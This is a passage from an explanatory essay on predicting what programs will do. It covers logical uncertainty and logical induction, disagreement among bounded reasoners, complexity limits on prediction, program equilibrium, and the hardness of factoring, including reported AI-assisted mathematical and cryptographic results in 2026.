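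DiGiovanni and Clifton add *conditional disclosure*, which lets a program reveal private information to another program depending on what that other program is committed to doing. Country 2 can agree to reveal everything on the condition that country 1's program is committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering a share equal to country 2's chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. A weak country 2 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. Averaged over both possibilities, country 1 gets 0.46, more than the 0.44 it expected from the low offer.

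The disclosure has to be verifiable, or a weak country 2 would claim to be strong, but it doesn't always have to be conditional. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2022), an earlier version of the work, considers the same dispute without the weak point. A strong country 2 would then admit the inspectors, and country 1, knowing this, would take a refusal as proof of weakness. Refusing is also an action, and under this policy it fully distinguishes a weak country from a strong one. Conditions would also be unnecessary if the inspectors could report only on the army.

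DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with conditional disclosure, the players can reach any achievable outcome in equilibrium if it gives each player at least a certain minimum. That minimum is what the player could still secure if the others shared their information with one another, hid it from that player, and tried to leave that player as badly off as possible. These outcomes include every efficient one, meaning every outcome where nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. Without disclosure, an outcome must also give no player a reason to lie about its private information, and this requirement can rule out all the efficient outcomes.

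The theorem treats the devices that make these commitments as abstract objects. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs that come close to the same result by simulating one another, though they acknowledge that no existing AI system or human institution is transparent enough for this.

A more basic difficulty is that a country's program may contain the facts the country wants to hide. If country 2's source code includes the location of its weak point, showing the code reveals the location. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the decision rule and the private data in separate modules and showing only the first. They also suggest putting copies of both programs in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other in full but can report only their decisions and whatever each has agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Both proposals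 require someone to separate the program's procedure from its observations, which the original program may not have done.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. They instead have each agent announce only what it proposes to do in the current situation, which reveals just one row of its policy. The agents see one another's proposals and decide whether to commit, and the proposals become binding only if everyone commits. Zhu and colleagues prove that this is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would otherwise do better by defecting, whatever the other did. But every agent in their model sees the whole situation, so their method doesn't address a case like country 2's, in which one side knows something that the other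 doesn't.

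## How can someone who has both the program and the inputs still be uncertain?

Clara knows the factoring rule and can see her card, but she gives the agent a 50% chance of turning left because she can't factor the number. Her estimate breaks the rules of probability, even though it seems sensible.

One of those rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, because B is true in every case where A is. Suppose the agent will turn left. The factoring rule and the number on the card together imply this, and Clara is certain of both, so she should also be certain of "left". If the agent will turn right, she should be certain of "right" for the same reason, so assigning 50% breaks the rule in either case.

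Garrabrant and colleagues give a more extreme example. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in standard logic a true statement follows from any statement. A perfect reasoner therefore has to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner with this kind of logical omniscience has nothing to discover in mathematics.

The usual defence of the rules of probability is about betting. Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 argued that if someone's odds break these rules, a bookmaker can offer her a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that look fair by those odds but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose Clara sells, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the agent turns left. If the smaller prime factor of the number on her card ends in 1 or 3, she will lose 50 cents in every possible world, since the number has the same factors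 in all of them.

Boris would lose the same 50 cents to a buyer who had peeked at his card. The theory doesn't count this against him, because a different card could have been on the table. It does count Clara's loss against her, although her buyer only needed to know a fact of arithmetic that she didn't. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is too strong, because only a logically omniscient reasoner could be safe from every such buyer.

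### Betting on a remote digit of π

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem for the theory of personal probability. To comply with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than she could win. Savage wanted a theory that took this cost into account.

Suppose a ticket costs 5 cents and pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bettor who gives each of the ten digits an equal chance expects to gain 5 cents by buying it. If she calculates the digit first, she will buy the ticket only if the digit is a 7. That gives her a 10% chance of gaining 95 cents, or 9.5 cents on average. The calculation is therefore worth 4.5 cents to her, and the theory should recommend skipping it if it costs more. These figures depend on her giving 7 a 10% chance. The standard theory doesn't allow that, because it assumes she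 already knows the digit, which makes calculating it worth nothing.

The British mathematician I. J. Good had recognized the difficulty by 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners. Ian Hacking, in the same year as Savage, suggested that an implication should constrain people only once they know about it. Clara could then stay at 50% until she learns the factors. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals don't tell us what to believe before we have a proof. Hacking's rule would also let Clara say 3% or 99%.

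In 1964, Haim Gaifman asked what probabilities a reasoner with unlimited time to think should assign. It should give every theorem a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0, and should never think a sentence more probable than one it implies. Gaifman also wanted a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a generalization, and finds them all true, to approach certainty about it. No program can do all of this. If its probabilities become consistent in the long run, it will never become sure of some true generalizations.

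In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) treat Savage's challenge as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that someone can learn just by thinking or computing. They compare two existing strategies with their own.

One strategy is to relax the requirement that anyone who gives probabilities to some statements must also give them to every combination of those statements formed with "and", "or" and "not". Clara could then have a probability for "left" without having one for every piece of arithmetic that connects it to her card. This removes the conflict but leaves her without guidance about the steps she would take if she started factoring.

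The other strategy uses Good's fictional Statistician's Stooge, who passes on only part of the data. Suppose the Stooge takes Clara's card before she sees it and tells her only that it comes from a large pack in which half the cards lead left. Her 50% is now consistent, because she is in the same position as Boris. But the real Clara has seen the number, and if she reasons as though she hadn't, she violates the principle of *total evidence*, which requires people to use everything they know.

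Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to accept that people like Clara are inconsistent and to measure how inconsistent they are. Their *rate of incoherence* compares the loss a bookmaker could force on someone with the size of the bets. For example, if the agent will turn left, someone who sells $1 tickets on "left" for 50 cents is sure to lose half the payout, while someone who sells them for 90 cents is sure to lose a tenth. So thinking can make a person more consistent before she reaches the answer. But Clara can't work out how much she would lose on her card without knowing which way the agent will turn.

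### Considering something impossible

It is also hard to say what two possibilities Clara is giving 50% each. Boris can imagine one card on the table that leads left and another that leads right, and both could exist. Clara is also considering two outcomes, but one of them contradicts arithmetic.

Some philosophers have responded by adding impossible states to the possible ones. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) cites work from 1975 and 1983 on "impossible possible states", which let a reasoner use ordinary probability theory without being logically omniscient. But such states are strange to describe. Suppose the card is 143, which is 11 × 13, and in some impossible state its smaller prime is 7. Since 7 × 20 is 140 and 7 × 21 is 147, this state has a whole number between 20 and 21. Arithmetic rules out such a number, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction.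 So if the state included all the consequences of what is true in it, the agent would turn both left and right.

An impossible state is useful, then, only if it leaves out some of its logical consequences. Mathematicians seem to reason well with such states. Asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, a mathematician may say that some elliptic curves would not be modular, which is the link the theorem's proof relied on, but she won't say that everything would follow.

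Garrabrant and colleagues use what has been proved so far to decide which states to include. In their theory, a *world* is any way of labelling sentences true or false. They include a world on a given day if it agrees with all the theorems available by then and follows the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". They therefore include the world where the agent makes the wrong turn on Clara's card until a proof rules it out.

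### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues' theory, *logical induction*, addresses the question Hacking left open. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. Each sentence in some formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50% on a certain day, anyone can buy shares from her or sell them to her at 50 cents each. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps producing theorems. By day n, for example, it might have produced every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

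The traders in this market are programs. Each day a trader produces a strategy that turns the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. It has to be efficient, which means that the time it takes on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Its orders also have to change continuously with the prices, so it can't jump from buying to selling when a price reaches 50 cents. (Otherwise, a sentence about its own price might have no workable price.)

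To value a trader's holdings on day n, we work out what they would be worth in every world still in play. Let Tᵢ stand for the trades on day i, including the cash paid or received, and let Dₙ be the theorems available by day n. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that meets it.

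Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. From then on, each share costs 50 cents and is worth $1 in every remaining world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or disproves. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, but no proof of either. Each share pays $1 if its sentence is true. If shares in the two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every world not yet ruled out.

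The criterion is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. It allows someone who happens to know the factors of Clara's number to win 50 cents from her, but it rules out any efficient method for making such gains without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. A trader's orders change continuously with the price, so if it buys a share at one price and sells it at another, there must be a price in between where it does neither. The program goes through a list of efficient traders, combines more of them each day into one large trader, and finds prices that this large trader can't exploit.

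### What the prices learn

The price of every sentence approaches a limit. The limit is $1 if the sentence is a theorem, zero if it has a disproof, and strictly between the two if it has neither. In the limit, the prices as a whole are consistent in Gaifman's sense.

A reasoner can easily get the theorems right eventually by giving every sentence a probability of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof appears. The more interesting guarantees are about the probabilities assigned before a proof appears.

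Suppose a program gets rapidly slower as its input grows but only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, and there is no general proof of this. We could still prove it for any particular input n by running the program, but the run might not finish until day 2ⁿ or much later. The price on day n of "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows, however slow the program is.

The proof uses a trader that waits for a day when a share in that day's sentence costs less than 99 cents. It buys one share, waits for the sentence to be proved, and then looks for another cheap sentence. It gains at least a cent each time and never has more than $1 at risk. If cheap sentences kept appearing forever, this trader would exploit the market. So after some day, each new sentence must cost at least 99 cents. The same argument works for any other price below $1.

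Suppose an efficient program with no random element makes the factoring agent a card with a longer number each day by choosing two primes and multiplying them. The correct predictions, such as "left on card 1" and "right on card 2", are theorems, and an efficient program can list them because the card-making program has the primes before it multiplies them. A logical inductor's prices will therefore come to predict the agent's turns, even if nobody knows an efficient way to factor the numbers. One of the inductor's many traders contains the card-making procedure, and it would exploit any prices that kept departing from the correct predictions.

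In other cases no efficient trader has an advantage. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the digits of π at positions set by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even the fourth position is hopelessly far out. Suppose that 7s make up a tenth of these digits, and that no efficient way of selecting some of them, even one that uses the market's prices, picks out 7s more or less often than that. Then the price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" approaches 10 cents, which is the probability that Savage's bettor needed. The digits are fixed, and they look random only to a reasoner who can't compute them in time. (Some measures of information are also relative to a reasoner in this way.)

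A reasoner can assign the right probabilities to such questions and still have a bad record. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a separate unpredictable digit of π decides whether the sentences in each block are all true or all false. In advance, 50% is the right probability for each sentence. But the tenth block contains a billion sentences, about 90% of all those so far, so one digit decides whether most of the sentences so far are true or false.

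The theory also addresses part of Anna's problem. If the language contains symbols that the axioms leave completely open, those symbols can represent observations, such as the turns of an agent whose rule is unknown. Up to a constant factor, the long-run prices give any sequence of observations at least as much probability as Solomonoff's method does, and they can give some sequences arbitrarily more.

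### No deadline

These guarantees describe what happens as the number of days grows without end, and there is no useful limit on how long the guaranteed behavior takes to appear. We could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that on day 17 an inductor might price a sentence at 1 cent and its conjunction with another sentence at 12 cents, although two sentences can't be more likely to both be true than either is on its own.

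*Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm has to take more and more traders into account and find prices that none of them can exploit. A version that considered only faster traders, such as those that need about n² steps on day n, would run faster. But its prices would be safe only from those traders, so there would be fewer patterns it was guaranteed to learn.

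The algorithm also has no way to choose which calculations to do. Savage's bettor wanted to know whether a particular calculation was worth the effort, and logical induction doesn't help with that or give Clara a number for her bet today. It does offer a standard of good reasoning that a program can meet while it is still uncertain about what follows from its information.

### Disagreement without different information

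If Clara can be uncertain without missing any facts, two people with the same facts can presumably disagree. Perfect reasoners with the same facts must agree, at least if they start from the same *prior*, the probabilities they would assign before getting any information. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that even if two such reasoners have different information, they can't disagree once their opinions are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

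Cowen and Hanson explain the argument with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. Suppose it is common knowledge that John thinks the car is six years old and Mary thinks it is three. In every state of the world where this is so, John's information supports an estimate of six years, though what he saw may differ from state to state. So someone with the same prior who knew only that the world was in one of these states should also estimate six. By the same reasoning about Mary, this person should estimate three. No one can make both estimates at once, so the situation can't arise.

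Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers *Bayesian wannabes*, people who want to reason this way but lack the computing power. A wannabe wants her estimates to be as close as possible to those she would make as a perfect reasoner. Hanson assumes that two wannabes share a prior and agree that their estimates pass certain easily computed consistency checks. He proves that they can then agree to disagree about something, such as the age of the car, only if they also agree to disagree about an average error to a similar degree.

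For example, Mary might think that John's limited reasoning makes him overestimate the ages of cars by three years, on average over all the states the cars could be in. This average is the same whichever state is real, so seeing the car more clearly wouldn't help either of them estimate it. Someone with enough computing power could work it out by thinking alone, as with a digit of π. So if John and Mary disagree about the average error, differences in what they have seen don't explain it.

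Hanson's result doesn't show that most human disagreements come from unfinished calculations. People with different priors can keep disagreeing even if they calculate perfectly. Cowen and Hanson suspect this is common, because people start out believing they reason better than others. The result also applies only once opinions are common knowledge, so before John and Mary talk, they may disagree because one of them had a better view.

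Limits on computation also don't justify ignoring the other person. Cowen and Hanson point out that John's estimate depends partly on how he thinks about the problem, and he may not know whether his way of thinking is more reliable than Mary's. If he doesn't know, he should give some weight to her estimate even if she saw exactly what he saw.

### A program that everyone understood

Soares's program searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shorter than a googol symbols. It is an even simpler case than Clara's card because it takes no input. Until November 2026, people who understood every line of the program still had to treat both "proof found" and "no proof found" as possible results, although only one ever was.

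They could make an informed guess. Understanding AI notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. But even if it was true, it might have had no proof in the program's formal language, or only proofs that were too long. Someone who was 95% sure that it was true, and 90% sure that it had a short enough proof if so, would have given "proof found" a probability of about 86%.

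When somebody would find a proof was a separate question that depended on people and computers as well as mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that forecasters had still put the date at 2035 a week earlier.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified Levent Alpöge's proof the day after he released it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis exactly as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, defines it. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, and two of them have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

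*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the size of the exported proof as 61,570,595,788 bytes, which is less than a googol by a factor of more than 10⁸⁹. The proof settles the output of Soares's program if the program accepts proofs in Lean's logic, but not if it accepts only proofs from the standard axioms of arithmetic, which are weaker.

The only change since 2015 was that Alpöge and Claude had done the necessary reasoning. Most people who now know the answer haven't followed that reasoning. They have read that the checkers accepted the proof, which is an observation about the world. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that even Alpöge described releasing a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. But people could in principle have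 worked out the answer themselves, as Clara could.

Nobody found the answer by running Soares's program either. If it tried every string of bytes in order of length, it would have to test a number of strings with about 148 billion digits before finding a proof as long as Alpöge's. Even if the shortest proof is only a million bytes long, that number would have about 2.4 million digits. Checking Alpöge's finished proof took three minutes and 15 seconds in the fastest run Sutherland lists.

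## Must a predictor do as much work as the agent?

People learned the output of Soares's program by a *shortcut*, a way to find an agent's output with substantially less work than running its procedure. Some shortcuts are obvious. If a program counts to a trillion and then turns left, anyone who reads it can predict the turn without counting.

Clara wants a shortcut fast enough for her 600-digit card. Mathematicians have proved that no single method provides shortcuts for all programs, but nobody has proved that the factoring agent has no fast shortcut.

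### The time hierarchy theorem

Suppose someone claims to have a fast universal predictor. Given any program, its input and a number T, it works out in only T/2 steps which choice the program will make within T steps. We can use this predictor to build a program, D, that it gets wrong.

D takes the text of a program as input and uses the predictor to find out which way that program would turn within T steps if given its own text. Then D turns the other way. If the prediction is that the program won't turn in time, D turns left. T depends on the length of the text. For example, it could be 2ⁿ for a text of n characters.

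Now we give D its own text. The predictor needs only T/2 steps, so D finishes in time. D then turns the opposite way from the prediction, so the predictor is either wrong about D or slower than its maker claimed. The argument also works against a predictor that needs 90% of T, because D needs only a few extra steps to copy the text and reverse the answer.

The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, makes this general. In its usual form, it states that for any reasonable function T(n), there is a yes-or-no problem that some program can solve in T(n) steps on inputs of length n, but no program can solve in a number of steps that grows more slowly than T(n)/log T(n). So no general method can predict all programs much faster than running them.

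The theorem is about families of inputs that keep getting longer. It doesn't apply to any single input, because a program can store a single answer in advance. For example, one of the two one-line programs "print left" and "print right" correctly predicts the agent's turn on Clara's card in a single step, but Clara doesn't know which one.

We could repair the universal predictor in the same way, by storing the right answer for D. But the repaired predictor is a new program, and we can build a new D from it.

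The theorem also doesn't settle which everyday programs have shortcuts. D is an artificial program built only to defeat one predictor. The factoring agent may be much easier to predict, and some versions of it certainly are. For example, if the agent tries primes in order, a predictor can use a faster factoring method.

### The price of running someone else's program

A predictor without a shortcut can still simulate the agent. How much more does this cost than being the agent?

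Theorists usually answer this question for *Turing machines*, simple model computers that read and write symbols on tapes, one cell at a time. A general simulator has a fixed number of tapes, while the machines it imitates may have more, so it spends extra time moving back and forth. A 1966 result showed that it can simulate a run of T steps in about T log T steps. The logarithm in the time hierarchy theorem comes from this slowdown, since the usual proof has one program simulate all the others. For a run of a trillion steps (T = 10¹²), log₂ T is about 40, so the simulator needs roughly 40 times as many steps, ignoring constants. On a computer with ordinary memory, the slowdown can be only a constant factor.

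A predictor can use far less memory than the agent it simulates. A run of a trillion steps might write on a trillion cells, but in 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that simulating a run of T steps needs at most about T/log T cells, or 25 billion in this example. That remained the best result for general multitape machines for 50 years, until Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that √(T log T) cells are enough, ignoring constants. For a trillion steps, that is about 6.3 million cells.

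Williams's simulator divides the run into blocks of about √(T log T) steps. Each block depends only on the machine's state when the block begins and on the few stretches of tape it visits, as earlier blocks left them. The last block therefore depends on a few earlier blocks, which depend on a few others, and so on back to the start, forming a tree. The simulator can recompute any block when it needs it instead of storing the result. Working through the tree in the obvious way would still need about T memory cells, because the simulator would have to keep some results at every level. It avoids this with a method that James Cook and Ian Mertz found in 2024, which reuses the same cells at every level.

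The saving requires much more time. Within each block, the number of steps the method needs is exponential in the block's length. For blocks of 6.3 million steps, that number has nearly two million digits. Williams also notes that nobody knows how to extend the result to computers that can jump to any memory address, unless the pattern of jumps can be worked out in advance.

None of this helps Clara, because an agent that tries primes in order already has enough memory. It has to remember only the card, the current prime and some intermediate results.

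The result bears on which agents lack shortcuts, because Williams deduces from it that some problems a machine can solve with s memory cells take nearly s² steps on any multitape machine. Earlier general results of this kind gave a lower bound of only about s log s steps. A machine with s cells can run for a number of steps exponential in s before it repeats itself, so such problems might be far harder than anyone has proved.

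### Predicting the outline

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if finding its state after t steps takes about as much work as going through all t steps.

Wolfram's main examples are *cellular automata*. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells that all change colour in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Some of these rules produce patterns so irregular that nobody has found a way to work out a later row without working out every row before it. For most of the natural examples, nobody has proved that such a shortcut is impossible, so their irreducibility is still a conjecture.

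In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether such automata become more predictable if we ignore some of the detail. They grouped cells into blocks and gave each block a single colour based on the cells inside it. They then looked for a simpler rule for the blocks that would always give, in one step, the same block colours as several steps of the original rule. They found such rules for 240 of the 256 automata, including rule 110, which can run any computer program given the right starting pattern. An automaton can therefore have a shortcut for its blocks even if it has none for its individual cells.

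A predictor who can't do the whole computation may still be able to answer a less detailed question. If the factoring agent is about to read a billion cards with randomly chosen primes, Clara can predict that it will turn left about half the time without factoring any of the cards. This works because the question is about the whole pack, so she can ignore the individual turns. A single turn is either left or right, so a question about it can't be made less detailed.

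### When two programs simulate each other

In the trust game that Kovařík and colleagues study, only Alice can pay to simulate. If Bob's robot could simulate her in return, it would have to run her program, which would run the robot's program, which would run hers, and so on. If each program finished only after its simulation of the other had finished, each would have to take longer than the other. That is impossible, so at least one of them would never finish.

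Faster computers don't solve this, and in some cases there is no answer to find. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people planning a holiday. The first will go if and only if the second goes, and the second will go if and only if the first stays at home. No pair of decisions fits both plans. If each instead plans to go if and only if the other does, two pairs fit, since both could go or both could stay at home. Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, uses a similar circular dependence to prove that two computers can't both be able to predict every system in advance, even if they are infinitely fast.

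Two programs that only have to match each other's moves can escape the regress. One method, from Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), is to skip the simulation occasionally. In the prisoner's dilemma, Oesterheld's program cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move.

Suppose two copies of this program meet, with ε = 0.05. Each simulated copy has a 5% chance of stopping the chain, so the average chain has 20 calls, and only about 0.6% of chains have more than 100. The last copy cooperates, the one that simulated it does the same, and so on back up the chain, so the two programs always cooperate.

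Skipping the simulation makes the program slightly exploitable. Suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Oesterheld's program cooperates 5% of the time against a program that always defects, so the defector gets 1.2 on average, compared with the 3 it would have got by cooperating.

The simulated copies must draw their own random bits. If each simulation reused the original program's bits, every copy of Alice's or Bob's program would make the same choice as its original. The chain would then either stop within the first two calls or never stop, and with ε = 0.05 it would go on forever about 90% of the time. In this case, a simulator does better with less information about the other program's inputs.

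The second method replaces simulation with proof. Each program searches through all proofs of up to k symbols for one showing that the other will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If k is large enough, both programs find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

But they find a proof, because of a version of Löb's theorem. In 1955, Martin Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Andrew Critch later proved a version for proofs of limited length, which is what real programs need. Here S is the statement that both programs cooperate. If S had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. This follows directly from the programs' code, so there is a short proof of "if S has a short proof, then S is true". Critch's theorem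 then implies that S has a short proof too, and if k is large enough, both programs find it and cooperate.

Neither program ever runs the other, so there is no regress. The method also works for non-identical programs if each can prove enough about the other. But it doesn't save work. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k, so a program that searches them blindly may take far longer than a simulation would. Someone who already has the proof can spare the program this search, just as the person who made Clara's card could spare her the factoring.

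### The fall of a hardness conjecture

Few beliefs about which problems are hard have proofs as firm as that of the time hierarchy theorem. People believe that factoring is hard mainly because decades of attempts have failed to find a fast method. For many other problems, theorists have shown that a fast method would contradict a widely accepted conjecture. In October 2026, one of the most important of these conjectures turned out to be false.

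The conjecture was about *3-SAT*, a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules, each involving up to three switches. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. There are 2ⁿ settings, so trying them all is impractical for large n. Cleverer methods were faster, but their running time still grew exponentially, for example as 1.3ⁿ. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which states that every method for solving 3-SAT must take exponential time in the worst case.

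On 26 October OpenAI released an algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that takes less time. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* explains that the algorithm also counts the satisfying settings exactly and uses only a polynomial amount of memory. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* adds that Anthropic announced a nearly identical refutation within hours, and that Anthropic estimates more than 800 published papers had relied on the hypothesis. The proofs in those papers are still valid, but they show only that a problem has no fast method if the hypothesis is true. Now that it has been refuted, they give no reason to think the problem is hard, though they don't show that it is easy.

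Williams, whose memory result came a year earlier, was a well-known sceptic of the hypothesis and told AFP of feeling vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). Paturi was surprised.

The new algorithm is a shortcut mostly in theory. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) for a puzzle with n switches. The exponent per switch is 1/√log n, which only halves when the puzzle grows from a thousand switches to a trillion.

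It wouldn't help Clara find the two primes that multiply to give the number on her card. She can turn that problem into a 3-SAT puzzle, with switches for the binary digits of the unknown primes and for each intermediate result of the multiplication. Her primes have about 1,000 binary digits each, so long multiplication involves about a million products of single digits, and the puzzle needs at least a million switches. With n = 10⁶, Aaronson's formula gives a number of steps roughly 100,000 digits long, while trying primes in order takes only 10²⁹⁷ divisions. Factoring didn't depend on the hypothesis anyway, because people knew factoring methods that take less than exponential time long before 2026.

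The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out, because the new algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *NP* is the class of those where a program can check a proposed "yes" that quickly, given a suitable hint. A proof that the two are equal would give Clara a polynomial-time method for factoring, because a factor is easy to check. A proof that they differ would rule out such a method for the hardest problems in NP, but nobody has shown that factoring is one of them, and most complexity theorists doubt that it is.

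Conjectures about hardness can also become theorems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) lists VP ≠ VNP among the AI-assisted proofs of 2026. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP means that some polynomials with short definitions can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. A factoring program can also compare numbers, inspect their digits and branch on the results, so the theorem doesn't show that Clara's problem is hard either.

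### How hard is Clara's card now?

The best factoring method for large numbers on ordinary computers is the *general number field sieve*. Theorists describe its speed with the formula

L[a, c] = exp(c (ln N)ᵃ (ln ln N)¹⁻ᵃ),

where N is the number to factor. If a is 1, the time grows exponentially with the number of digits, and if a is 0, it grows polynomially. For the number field sieve, a is 1/3 and c is about 1.92. On Clara's card this comes to roughly 10³⁵ steps, ignoring smaller terms. A predictor who uses the sieve therefore does about 10²⁶² times less work than an agent that tries primes in order. But a machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about two billion years.

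The estimate for the sieve relies on unproved assumptions about prime numbers. The best guarantee without such assumptions was L[1/2, 1], from a 1992 paper by Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance. On 25 November 2026 Google published a proof by its AI system Cogentic that improves this to L[1/3, 105], as Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports. For Clara's card, the old guarantee comes to about 10⁴³ steps and the new one to about 10¹⁹⁰⁰. By the same formula, the new guarantee's constant of 105 is so large that it is better only for numbers with more than about 18 trillion digits.

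The largest numbers of this kind that anyone has publicly factored are less than half as long as Clara's. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) describes how Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored a 260-digit number in September 2026. The calculation took about 4,900 days of graphics processor (GPU) time, spread over many GPUs, and cost the equivalent of about $414,000. AI agents helped make the software about ten times cheaper to run in its most expensive stage, but the algorithm was still the number field sieve. Later that month Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a number of 896 bits, or 270 digits. According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* (2026), this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, again without a significantly faster algorithm. By the formula, Clara's card would take more than ten billion times as much work.

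The next milestone is 1,024 bits, or 309 digits, once a standard key length in RSA, an encryption and signature system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Root.cz's *RSA je méně bezpečná, než se myslelo* estimates that factoring one such key would take one processor between half a million and a million years. It also describes an attack, found by researchers in San Diego and France, that takes only 1,380 processor-years. After getting the owner's device to sign a very large number of chosen messages, the attacker can forge the owner's signature on new ones without factoring the key.

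That attack works only on signatures without *padding*, fixed data that most systems add to a message before signing it. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with researchers from the same institutions, found that padding doesn't always prevent forgery. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more, forging a padded signature is no harder than forging an unpadded one. In tests, the forgery took less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key.

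The attack shows why we shouldn't assume that Clara needs to find the smaller prime. People had good reason to think that forging a signature was about as hard as factoring, but it turned out to be much easier. Clara's case is different, since a forged signature wouldn't give her the prime and her card doesn't come with a device that signs messages. But she needs only the prime's last digit, and there is no known proof that she has to find the rest of it first.

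The DeepMind agents also found that much of the work of factoring many keys of the same length can be shared. Their method reduces the average work for each further 1,024-bit key to about a thirtieth of what earlier techniques needed. Predicting the factoring agent on a large pack of 309-digit cards would therefore take much less work per card than predicting it on a single card. This doesn't help Clara, who has only one card, with a number twice as long.

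A quantum computer could make her card easy. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that such a machine could factor numbers in polynomial time. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits could factor a 617-digit number in less than a week (Jacobs, *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*). Quantum computers at the time had at most a few thousand.

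There may also be shortcuts that the public doesn't know about. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency announced, without naming the algorithms, that leading AI companies had told the government about findings that affect some current encryption, as 路老闆 notes. Rumours had already spread that an AI lab had found a polynomial-time method for factoring, but no lab had publicly claimed to have broken RSA, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

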